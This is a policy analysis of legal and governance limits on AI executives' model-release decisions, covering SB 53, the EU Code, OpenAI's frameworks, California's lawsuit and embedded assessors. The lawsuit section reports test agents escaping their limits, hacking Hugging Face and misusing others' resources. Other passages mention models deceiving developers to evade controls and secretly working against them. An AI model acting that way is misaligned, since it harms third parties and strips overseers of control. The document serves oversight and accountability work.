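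The duty of oversight now covers executives too. In January 2023, the same lower court ruled in a case against McDonald's former head of human resources over sexual harassment at the company. It held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. A chief executive's area is the whole company, so one who hid advisers' objections from the board might breach this duty. That gives directors a legal claim to information, though it is of little use if they never discover that anything was hidden.

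### What public benefit status changes

Public benefit status gives directors at Anthropic and at OpenAI's business even more freedom in practice. They must balance profit against the company's wider obligations, but they meet that duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved it. A board could therefore withhold a dangerous model, and could probably also release it.

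Under Delaware's statute, directors also owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people benefit from the company's purpose. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. KSL reported that Anthropic's expected valuation was $1.5 trillion, at which a 2% stake would be worth $30 billion. Listing its shares would therefore make it far easier to find shareholders entitled to sue.

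OpenAI's business differs in that its directors must put the mission first on safety rather than balance it against other interests. A court might hold them to that stricter standard, but only if someone with the right to sue brought a case.

### Who could sue over a reckless release

| Who | What they could sue over | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Directors or officers who acted in bad faith or ignored warnings | They must usually show why the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue |
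| Shareholders of a public benefit corporation with a large enough stake | Directors who failed to balance the company's purpose against profit | Almost any reasoned decision meets the standard |
| OpenAI's nonprofit, as a shareholder | Directors who failed to put the mission first on safety | Most of its own directors have also served on the company's board |
| The attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI's breach of its 2025 terms, or misuse of its charitable assets | They depend largely on what OpenAI tells them |
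| People whom the model has harmed | The company's negligence, for example | They can sue only after the harm, and must prove that the release caused it |

Shareholders who sue directors on the company's behalf recover money for the company, not for people harmed by a release. They argue that the directors damaged the business, through fines, lost customers or a lower share price. They would therefore have little to claim if a release killed thousands of people but left the company richer.

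Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so a member of the public who thinks a model is too dangerous has no right to make them consider her safety. If she sues, courts generally require her to have suffered an injury or to face a specific one, and a small risk that everybody shares is seldom enough. If she waits until the model injures her, her lawsuit will come too late to stop its release.

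Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders, Piedmont Exedra reported. He lost, but the case reached a jury and put several directors under oath, which is how Kolter's two requests for delay became public. Musk's connection to the company was unusual, and someone who had never given OpenAI money would have struggled to get into court.

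## What the law requires of release decisions

A law could limit an executive's discretion over releases by naming who must approve them, setting a level of risk that nobody may accept, or making the company publish and follow its own rules. None of the main laws on frontier models names the person who decides. The European Union's Code of Practice limits risk but lets each company define the limit, while California relies mostly on companies' own rules.

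### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

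The framework has to cover ten subjects, two of which bear directly on who decides. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", and what internal governance ensures that it follows its own processes. It could satisfy both requirements with a committee, two officers or a chief executive acting alone. A framework that lets the chief executive overrule advisers is therefore lawful, and overruling them complies with that framework. The company must also describe how it defines its capability thresholds, but the law doesn't specify where they should be.

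SB 53 places firmer limits on what a company can say about its decision. By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

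This could matter to Harrow, whose chief executive discounted four hacking tasks and concluded that Harrow-4 was below the threshold. If Harrow published that conclusion and it was materially misleading, the company would be protected only if the conclusion was both sincere and reasonable. But somebody would first have to find out about the four tasks, and Harrow can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

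The law is less strict about changes to the framework. Like OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, it allows 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so the explanation can come after a release. This still improves on the unexplained revisions that Zhu found, because a company that never gives its reasons now breaks the law.

A company that violates its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The maximum for one violation would be 0.05% of the $2 billion Harrow expected to make from Harrow-4. The fine itself would hardly affect the release decision, though the company might suffer more from losing customers and political trust if it were found to have broken the law.

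The state could also have trouble discovering a violation. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly, but the final law does not require them. Companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 therefore depends a good deal on employees. It protects those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. It also protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The second ground matters more when a chief executive overrules his advisers, because he may not have violated anything. If an employee can show that her report contributed to her dismissal, the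 company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The legislature removed contractors from these protections, so an outside tester has less security than the employees she works with.

Large developers must also give these employees an internal channel for anonymous reports and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They need not share a report with an officer accused in it. These rules partly fill a gap in Anthropic's policy, which has no special rule for complaints about the chief executive. A director could learn of an override from these reports without relying on the person who made it, though possibly three months after the release.

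### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

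Under the safety chapter, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce them, for example by adding safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model. SB 53 contains no such rule. A signatory to the chapter writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. These should include measurable risk tiers and a safety margin, which leave it less discretion than the word "acceptable" alone would, but a company that wants to release a model can still choose tiers that permit the release.

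The Code also goes further than SB 53 in assigning responsibilities. Signatories must make particular people responsible for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the process is adequate. The Code suggests giving oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also its chief science officer, would not fit that description, though Anthropic could give the European role to somebody else.

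None of these people has to approve a release. Still, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed. The Commission may therefore know more than the public about who approved Astra.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53.

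These penalties apply to breaches of the Act, and a company can depart from the voluntary Code if it has another adequate way to comply with the Act. The Commission would probably find it easiest to act against a company that released a model after finding the risks unacceptable by its own criteria. It would find it harder to act against one that had set lenient criteria and met them.

### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

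New York nearly set its own limit on releases rather than leaving companies to write one. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have found a release unlawful even if the company had fully followed its framework. A reasonable objection was that nobody had agreed on what level of risk was unreasonable, so a developer might have learned the answer only when it lost in court.

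Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most reportable incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a chief executive had released a model before the required tests were finished, which an outsider reading a summary might never learn. But an auditor checking compliance would not object to an override that the framework allows, and neither would the outside reviewers that Anthropic promises will examine its procedures.

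The nearest thing to a federal rule is an agreement that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the agreement was described as a "statement of principles" and commits the companies voluntarily to "robust internal controls". It also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee, which could be useful checks if the auditor can see the advice an executive received and the committee can act on it. But the agreement is not legally enforceable, and a company that ignored it would not break federal law.

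### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has separate documents for its legal duties and its own safety policy. The Frontier Governance Framework, announced on 28 May 2026, is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic similarly separates its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

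A good reason to keep the documents apart is that companies would promise less and hesitate to try new commitments if every promise in a safety policy carried a legal penalty. But separating them may leave the clauses that matter most for executive discretion in the document with less legal force.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model | Residual risk must be "acceptable", or further safeguards must sufficiently minimise it |
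| Who decides | The chief executive or a designate | Names nobody, and refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework |
| Role of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Makes recommendations, which leadership can reject or do without | Its recommendations inform the written justification for accepting the risk |
| Most dangerous level in cybersecurity | Development must halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Describes nearly the same abilities, but imposes no separate duty to halt |
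| A rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards | OpenAI can lower its requirements under certain conditions | Contains no such exception |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Changes | The chief executive decides after SAG's advice | The legal department oversees changes, and material ones go to two boards or committees for oversight |

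On paper, the Frontier Governance Framework has a stricter release rule than the Preparedness Framework. It rules out deployment when the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, whereas the Preparedness Framework lets leadership accept "any residual risks". The Frontier Governance Framework also covers smaller disasters, and it includes harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

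The stricter wording may change little in practice, because the framework doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or who decides. For "additional detail" on governance, OpenAI refers readers to the page of the Preparedness Framework that gives final decisions to the chief executive. He apparently decides whether a model's risk is unacceptable, and therefore whether he is barred from releasing it.

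OpenAI must document why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and external experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". If that phrase applies only to the external experts, OpenAI must involve SAG. If it covers both, OpenAI could write the justification without SAG, much as the chief executive can decide without it under the Preparedness Framework. A regulator could press OpenAI on whether SAG must be involved, since a decision to override SAG would be easier to investigate if the justification had to address its advice.

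In Europe, the provider of OpenAI's models is a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risk. These directors and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) see material changes to the framework, but OpenAI does not give the directors an explicit vote on those changes or on releases. They could presumably object to offering a model in Europe, though a parent company can normally replace the directors of a subsidiary it owns.

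### Whether a breach of the Preparedness Framework breaks the law

OpenAI probably does not break SB 53 just by violating its Preparedness Framework. The law penalizes a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated a different document as that framework.

A strict reading of the Preparedness Framework suggests that OpenAI should have halted Astra's development in August. Even if that reading is right, California would struggle to fine OpenAI for failing to comply, because the Frontier Governance Framework allows development to continue when the residual risk is acceptable and doesn't require a halt merely because a model has reached the top cybersecurity tier.

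A regulator could make two arguments that the Preparedness Framework has some legal effect. First, whatever OpenAI calls it, it fits SB 53's definition of a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But SB 53 requires a company to comply with "a" framework, which suggests that the company can choose which document the law covers. Second, the official document refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for the rules on deployment. But this reference reads more like a pointer to background information than a promise to follow the appendix.

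The second argument is more promising. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, not just statements about its official framework. If OpenAI announced that SAG had reviewed a model's safeguards when it had not, that would be a false statement about risk management, even if only the Preparedness Framework required the review. A regulator could go further and argue that a company misleads the public by leaving a safety policy on its website while ignoring it. OpenAI could answer that it had interpreted the policy reasonably, which would be a strong defence where the text is as open to interpretation as "sufficiently minimize".

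General consumer law can also apply to misleading claims in voluntary documents, including the White House accord. The 2025 terms between OpenAI and the attorneys general limit the company's safety decisions independently of either framework. The status of the Preparedness Framework under SB 53 will remain uncertain until a court considers it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which its models escaped their limits. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's nonprofit and its business as defendants. It names no executives but leaves room for up to 100 defendants whom the state has not yet identified.

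The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people.

SB 53 is not among the laws cited on the complaint's title page, though a business practice can be unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law because it breaches another statute. The broader laws have some clear advantages, since SB 53 provides for fines but not for a court order changing how a company tests its models. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, with one exception for models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

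The state alleges that OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight, and that it deliberately left out or removed safeguards during its experiments. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint's introduction attributes these choices to OpenAI as a whole and does not identify who approved the tests.

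The allegation about removing safeguards is weaker than it sounds, since testing for dangerous abilities requires models that rarely refuse. The more serious allegation is that OpenAI ran such models without adequate containment or monitoring. Pachocki admitted that the company had underestimated the model that escaped and had not been monitoring it, which gives this allegation some support. His admission makes it harder to argue that nobody could have done better, but it does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

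Bonta has described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. That number comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, Myrow (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The state points to an agent that got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

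The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta had opened an investigation in September and issued a subpoena at the end of the month. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give briefings without handing over the documents that would show who made which decisions.

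OpenAI replied publicly that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The same problem at other labs doesn't show that OpenAI's tests were safe, but it could help the company argue that it took as much care as others in a new field. The state might reply that the whole field had been careless.

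California wants the court to order safer testing and development, and to make OpenAI give up profits from any unlawful conduct. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, but they would be far larger if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

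Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents and other safeguards. He also thought the case could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand evidence from the other before trial. That evidence might show whether anyone warned OpenAI's leaders about the test environment and how they responded, though a settlement could keep much of it private.

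The case is at an early stage, and no court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on it. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published about a week after the filing, described no further developments.

### Other lawsuits

Four days before California sued, several campaign groups, including Public Citizen, brought a case under the same Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the Hugging Face attack and incidents involving other developers' models. The groups want court orders rather than damages, but private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, must still show that they have lost money or property through the unfair practice.

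A lawsuit that Florida filed against OpenAI in June 2026 is more directly about a decision to release a model than the two Californian cases, which mainly concern other matters. The Florida Attorney General is seeking to hold Altman personally liable as well as the company. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only a week and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time.

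Nothing in the public record of the GPT-4o launch confirms this allegation. If Florida proved it, there would be a documented instance of Altman rejecting a request from his safety staff before a release. That would still not show that he overrode a recommendation from SAG, because staff can ask for more testing time without SAG advising against the launch.

Florida has also asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reported in October. SB 53 does not require such oversight.

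## Ways to limit or share the final decision

Proposals for limiting a chief executive's discretion range from requiring the executive to explain the decision to giving it to a government agency. The mild proposals take little time but leave the executive free to release any model. The strong ones can prevent a release, but a company can undermine most of them by letting the executive judge whether a model is dangerous enough for the rule to apply.

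### Published reasons and internal audit

A company could require its chief executive to publish any recommendation from safety advisers that he rejects, along with his reasons. OpenAI promises to publish only the reasons, so readers can't tell whether those reasons address an objection from its advisers.

Under such a rule, the chief executive of the fictional company Harrow would have to announce that his panel wanted to delay Harrow-4 because testers had got around its refusals within two days, and explain why he released it anyway. Writing the statement would take him a day at most, but customers and regulators would read it, and so would a court if somebody later used the model in an attack. He might decide that a month's delay was easier.

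But the rule covers only overrides. He would not have to explain his decision if he approved the launch before the panel reported, or if he discounted four of the 21 hacking tasks and concluded that the model was below the threshold. Harrow could close both gaps by requiring published reasons whenever a model's unadjusted score reaches the threshold, whatever the panel has advised.

Keeping the panel frank would be harder. If members knew that every objection would embarrass the company, they might soften their findings. Overrides would then become rarer without releases becoming safer. Harrow could reduce this pressure by sending the full advice to the board and publishing only a summary, though outsiders would see less.

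Internal auditors who report to the board should also check that the record is accurate. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that an internal audit team could find practices that don't work, correct the directors' understanding of the risk, and hear from whistleblowers.

An audit mainly limits powers that a chief executive can use quietly, such as deciding without advice or interpreting test results generously. The executive can still use them, but the directors are more likely to find out. Auditors usually check decisions afterwards, so they seldom delay a release. Schuett acknowledges that auditors add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that their value depends on their ability to spot bad practices. A company could hire auditors who can check that forms are signed but lack the expertise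 to judge a test of hacking ability.

### A risk officer with a protected job

A company could also appoint a senior risk officer whom the chief executive cannot dismiss without the board's consent. This would limit the chief executive's power over advisers without adding delay. However, the chief executive would still make the final decision and could release a model over the officer's objection.

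Banks already have officers of this kind, partly because regulators require them. The US Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. European Union law bars a large bank from removing its head of risk without the approval of the directors who supervise management. The Basel Committee, an international body of banking supervisors, recommended in 2015 that a bank also disclose publicly when it removes its chief risk officer.

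A case at the British bank HBOS shows why a risk officer might need this protection. The bank dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, in 2004. After it nearly collapsed in 2008, Moore told Parliament that he had lost his job for warning that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS denied this, and an inquiry by its auditor, KPMG, had sided with the bank. If the directors had had to announce and explain the dismissal, outsiders would at least have known about the dispute four years earlier.

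In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the finance professors Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied whether strong risk functions reduce losses. They scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive's, or if its board's risk committee was experienced and active. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. They also had lower tail risk, which is exposure to rare but very large losses. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

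Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns during the same crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive.

These results may not carry over to AI companies. A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and lend carefully, so the officer may not have caused the smaller losses. Ellul and Yerramilli also measured the officer's status and pay, not protection from dismissal. Banks often make bad loans, which gives a risk officer plenty of data, but an AI company has never seen the catastrophe it is trying to prevent. Most of the damage from such a catastrophe would also fall on people outside the company. Finally, a bank's risk officer has the backing of bank regulators, who can order the bank to change.

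Anthropic's policy does not specify who can dismiss its Responsible Scaling Officer, so the company could easily add a rule requiring approval from the directors elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A chief executive could still get around this protection by appointing a compliant officer, or by keeping a difficult one in the post while cutting their staff and excluding them from important meetings.

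### Joint approval and board approval

A risk officer with a secure job and a veto could stop a release. The chief executive could no longer override the officer, so the two would share the final decision. As the approval model predicts, the company would release fewer unsafe AI models and withhold more safe ones.

Joint approval is quick when both approvers agree, but a disagreement could delay the release indefinitely unless the company has decided in advance who resolves it. The company could send disagreements to the board within a week, which would limit the delay and ensure that directors heard the objection.

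The officer would also need an equal say in whether a model has crossed a threshold. Otherwise, the chief executive could avoid the veto by deciding that the model has not crossed one. Even then, the veto adds nothing if the officer never uses it, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the officer approved every model because all of them were safe or because the officer was afraid to object.

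The board could instead keep the decision to release any model above a stated threshold. How well this works depends on how the rule is worded. If Harrow's rule covers models that "have crossed the threshold", the chief executive can discount four tasks, arrive at a score of 17 and never consult the directors. If it covers any model that solves 20 tasks before anyone adjusts the score, the decision on Harrow-4 goes to the board automatically. The chief executive can still argue that the leaked solutions should not count, but he has to persuade the directors, who can ask the panel for its view.

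Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a similar way to decide whether safeguards are good enough. A company would set paired thresholds in advance, one for a dangerous ability and one for the safeguards it requires. If a model reached the first threshold and its safeguards could not reach the second, development would stop until they could. Harrow, for example, might require the safeguards of any model that solves 20 tasks to withstand expert testers for ten days. Harrow-4's safeguards, which lasted two days, would clearly fail that test, with no need to debate the meaning of "sufficiently".

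The numbers are hard to choose. Campos and colleagues would derive them from an explicit limit on risk, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts would then estimate which tasks a model would have to master to raise the odds of an attack by a given amount. For disasters that have never happened, such estimates may be little better than guesses. But if a company has written its estimates down, changing them in the week before a launch would leave a record.

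Board approval might take a few days if the evidence is ready and much longer if it isn't. *Not For Private Gain* noted that OpenAI's safety committee has often delayed models by asking for more data, so a company could save time by giving the directors complete evidence at the start.

The chief executive could still undermine the rule by sending the directors a long report the night before they decide, or by raising the threshold from 20 tasks to 25 if he controls amendments. To prevent this, the advisers would need the right to write to the board directly, and the board would need to approve changes to the threshold. Unless the rule also covered internal deployment, he could keep using the model inside the company while the directors deliberated.

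### Outside review of a safety case

Directors who vote on a release are still judging their own company's product. Outside reviewers can be more detached, but they need more than test results to review. A safety case would give them a structured argument to assess, of the kind Google DeepMind already requires internally. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries, which used them long before AI companies did.

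In a safety case, the developer makes a main claim, for example that releasing a model will not create an unacceptable risk of a severe cyberattack. It then breaks this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which evidence the conclusion depends on. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough, and suggests that safety cases could also inform decisions about internal deployment.

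Harrow might claim in its safety case that Harrow-4 is not good enough at hacking to be dangerous, that its safeguards would stop most attackers, and that the rest could use the rival's model. A reviewer could test the claim about hacking by replacing the four leaked tasks with new ones of the same difficulty. If the model solved three of them, its score would be 20, and the claim would fail. She could then ask why safeguards that lasted two days would stop an attacker who kept trying for longer. Harrow might still defend its claim about the rival's model, but it would have to acknowledge how much the release depended on that claim.

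This kind of review limits the chief executive's power to judge thresholds and safeguards. He keeps the final decision unless he needs the reviewer's acceptance to release the model. The review would probably take several weeks, so Harrow would miss its launch date.

A company can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. The British air force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, approved their work without checking it properly.

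Reviewers of AI models need access as well as independence. AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that credible audits require deep, secure access to non-public information. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare its model for the test.

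### Embedded assessors in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to offer deeper access to outsiders they call embedded evaluators or assessors, who work inside the company for weeks or months. On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit them and said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

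These promises were difficult to turn into contracts. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as of 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

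On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first agreement to give an outside evaluator employee-level access. Six people from METR received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

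The independent evaluators at Anthropic still do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. The company generally aims to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

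METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish.

Redactions can still remove a great deal, as an earlier METR project at Anthropic shows. METR studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating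 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. This is a serious reason to redact, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

The same project shows how little authority an assessor has. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, recounts that when METR published its report on 5 November, its staff member Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her comment had no effect under Anthropic's policy, because the threshold counted as met only when the company announced its own determination, which it did five days later. METR's work may have influenced that decision, although McCandlish had already said that Anthropic was preparing an analysis of where it stood against the policy.

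### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see material including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on the needs of each assessment. Passages quoted by Mowshowitz show that the terms vary a good deal.

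| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed claims and models; staff selected by OpenAI | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed | Findings, with redactions of confidential information |
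| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks; selected models and researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without a detailed public definition | Some lessons, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and that Apollo can suggest employees to interview.

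Critics replied that employees do not work under such conditions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

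Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, so he was not neutral, but he knew how such access worked in practice. OpenAI responded that the industry does not yet have standards for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

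*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, notes that METR had set out a more demanding standard in October. Under that standard, assessors would ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. By that measure, and by Altman's own words, OpenAI has not yet kept his promise.

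The restriction on interviews matters most for release decisions because an employee who knows that an executive dismissed a warning may not be on the approved list, and the warning may appear only in an internal message. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 would come closest to such a check, because OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its release decisions.

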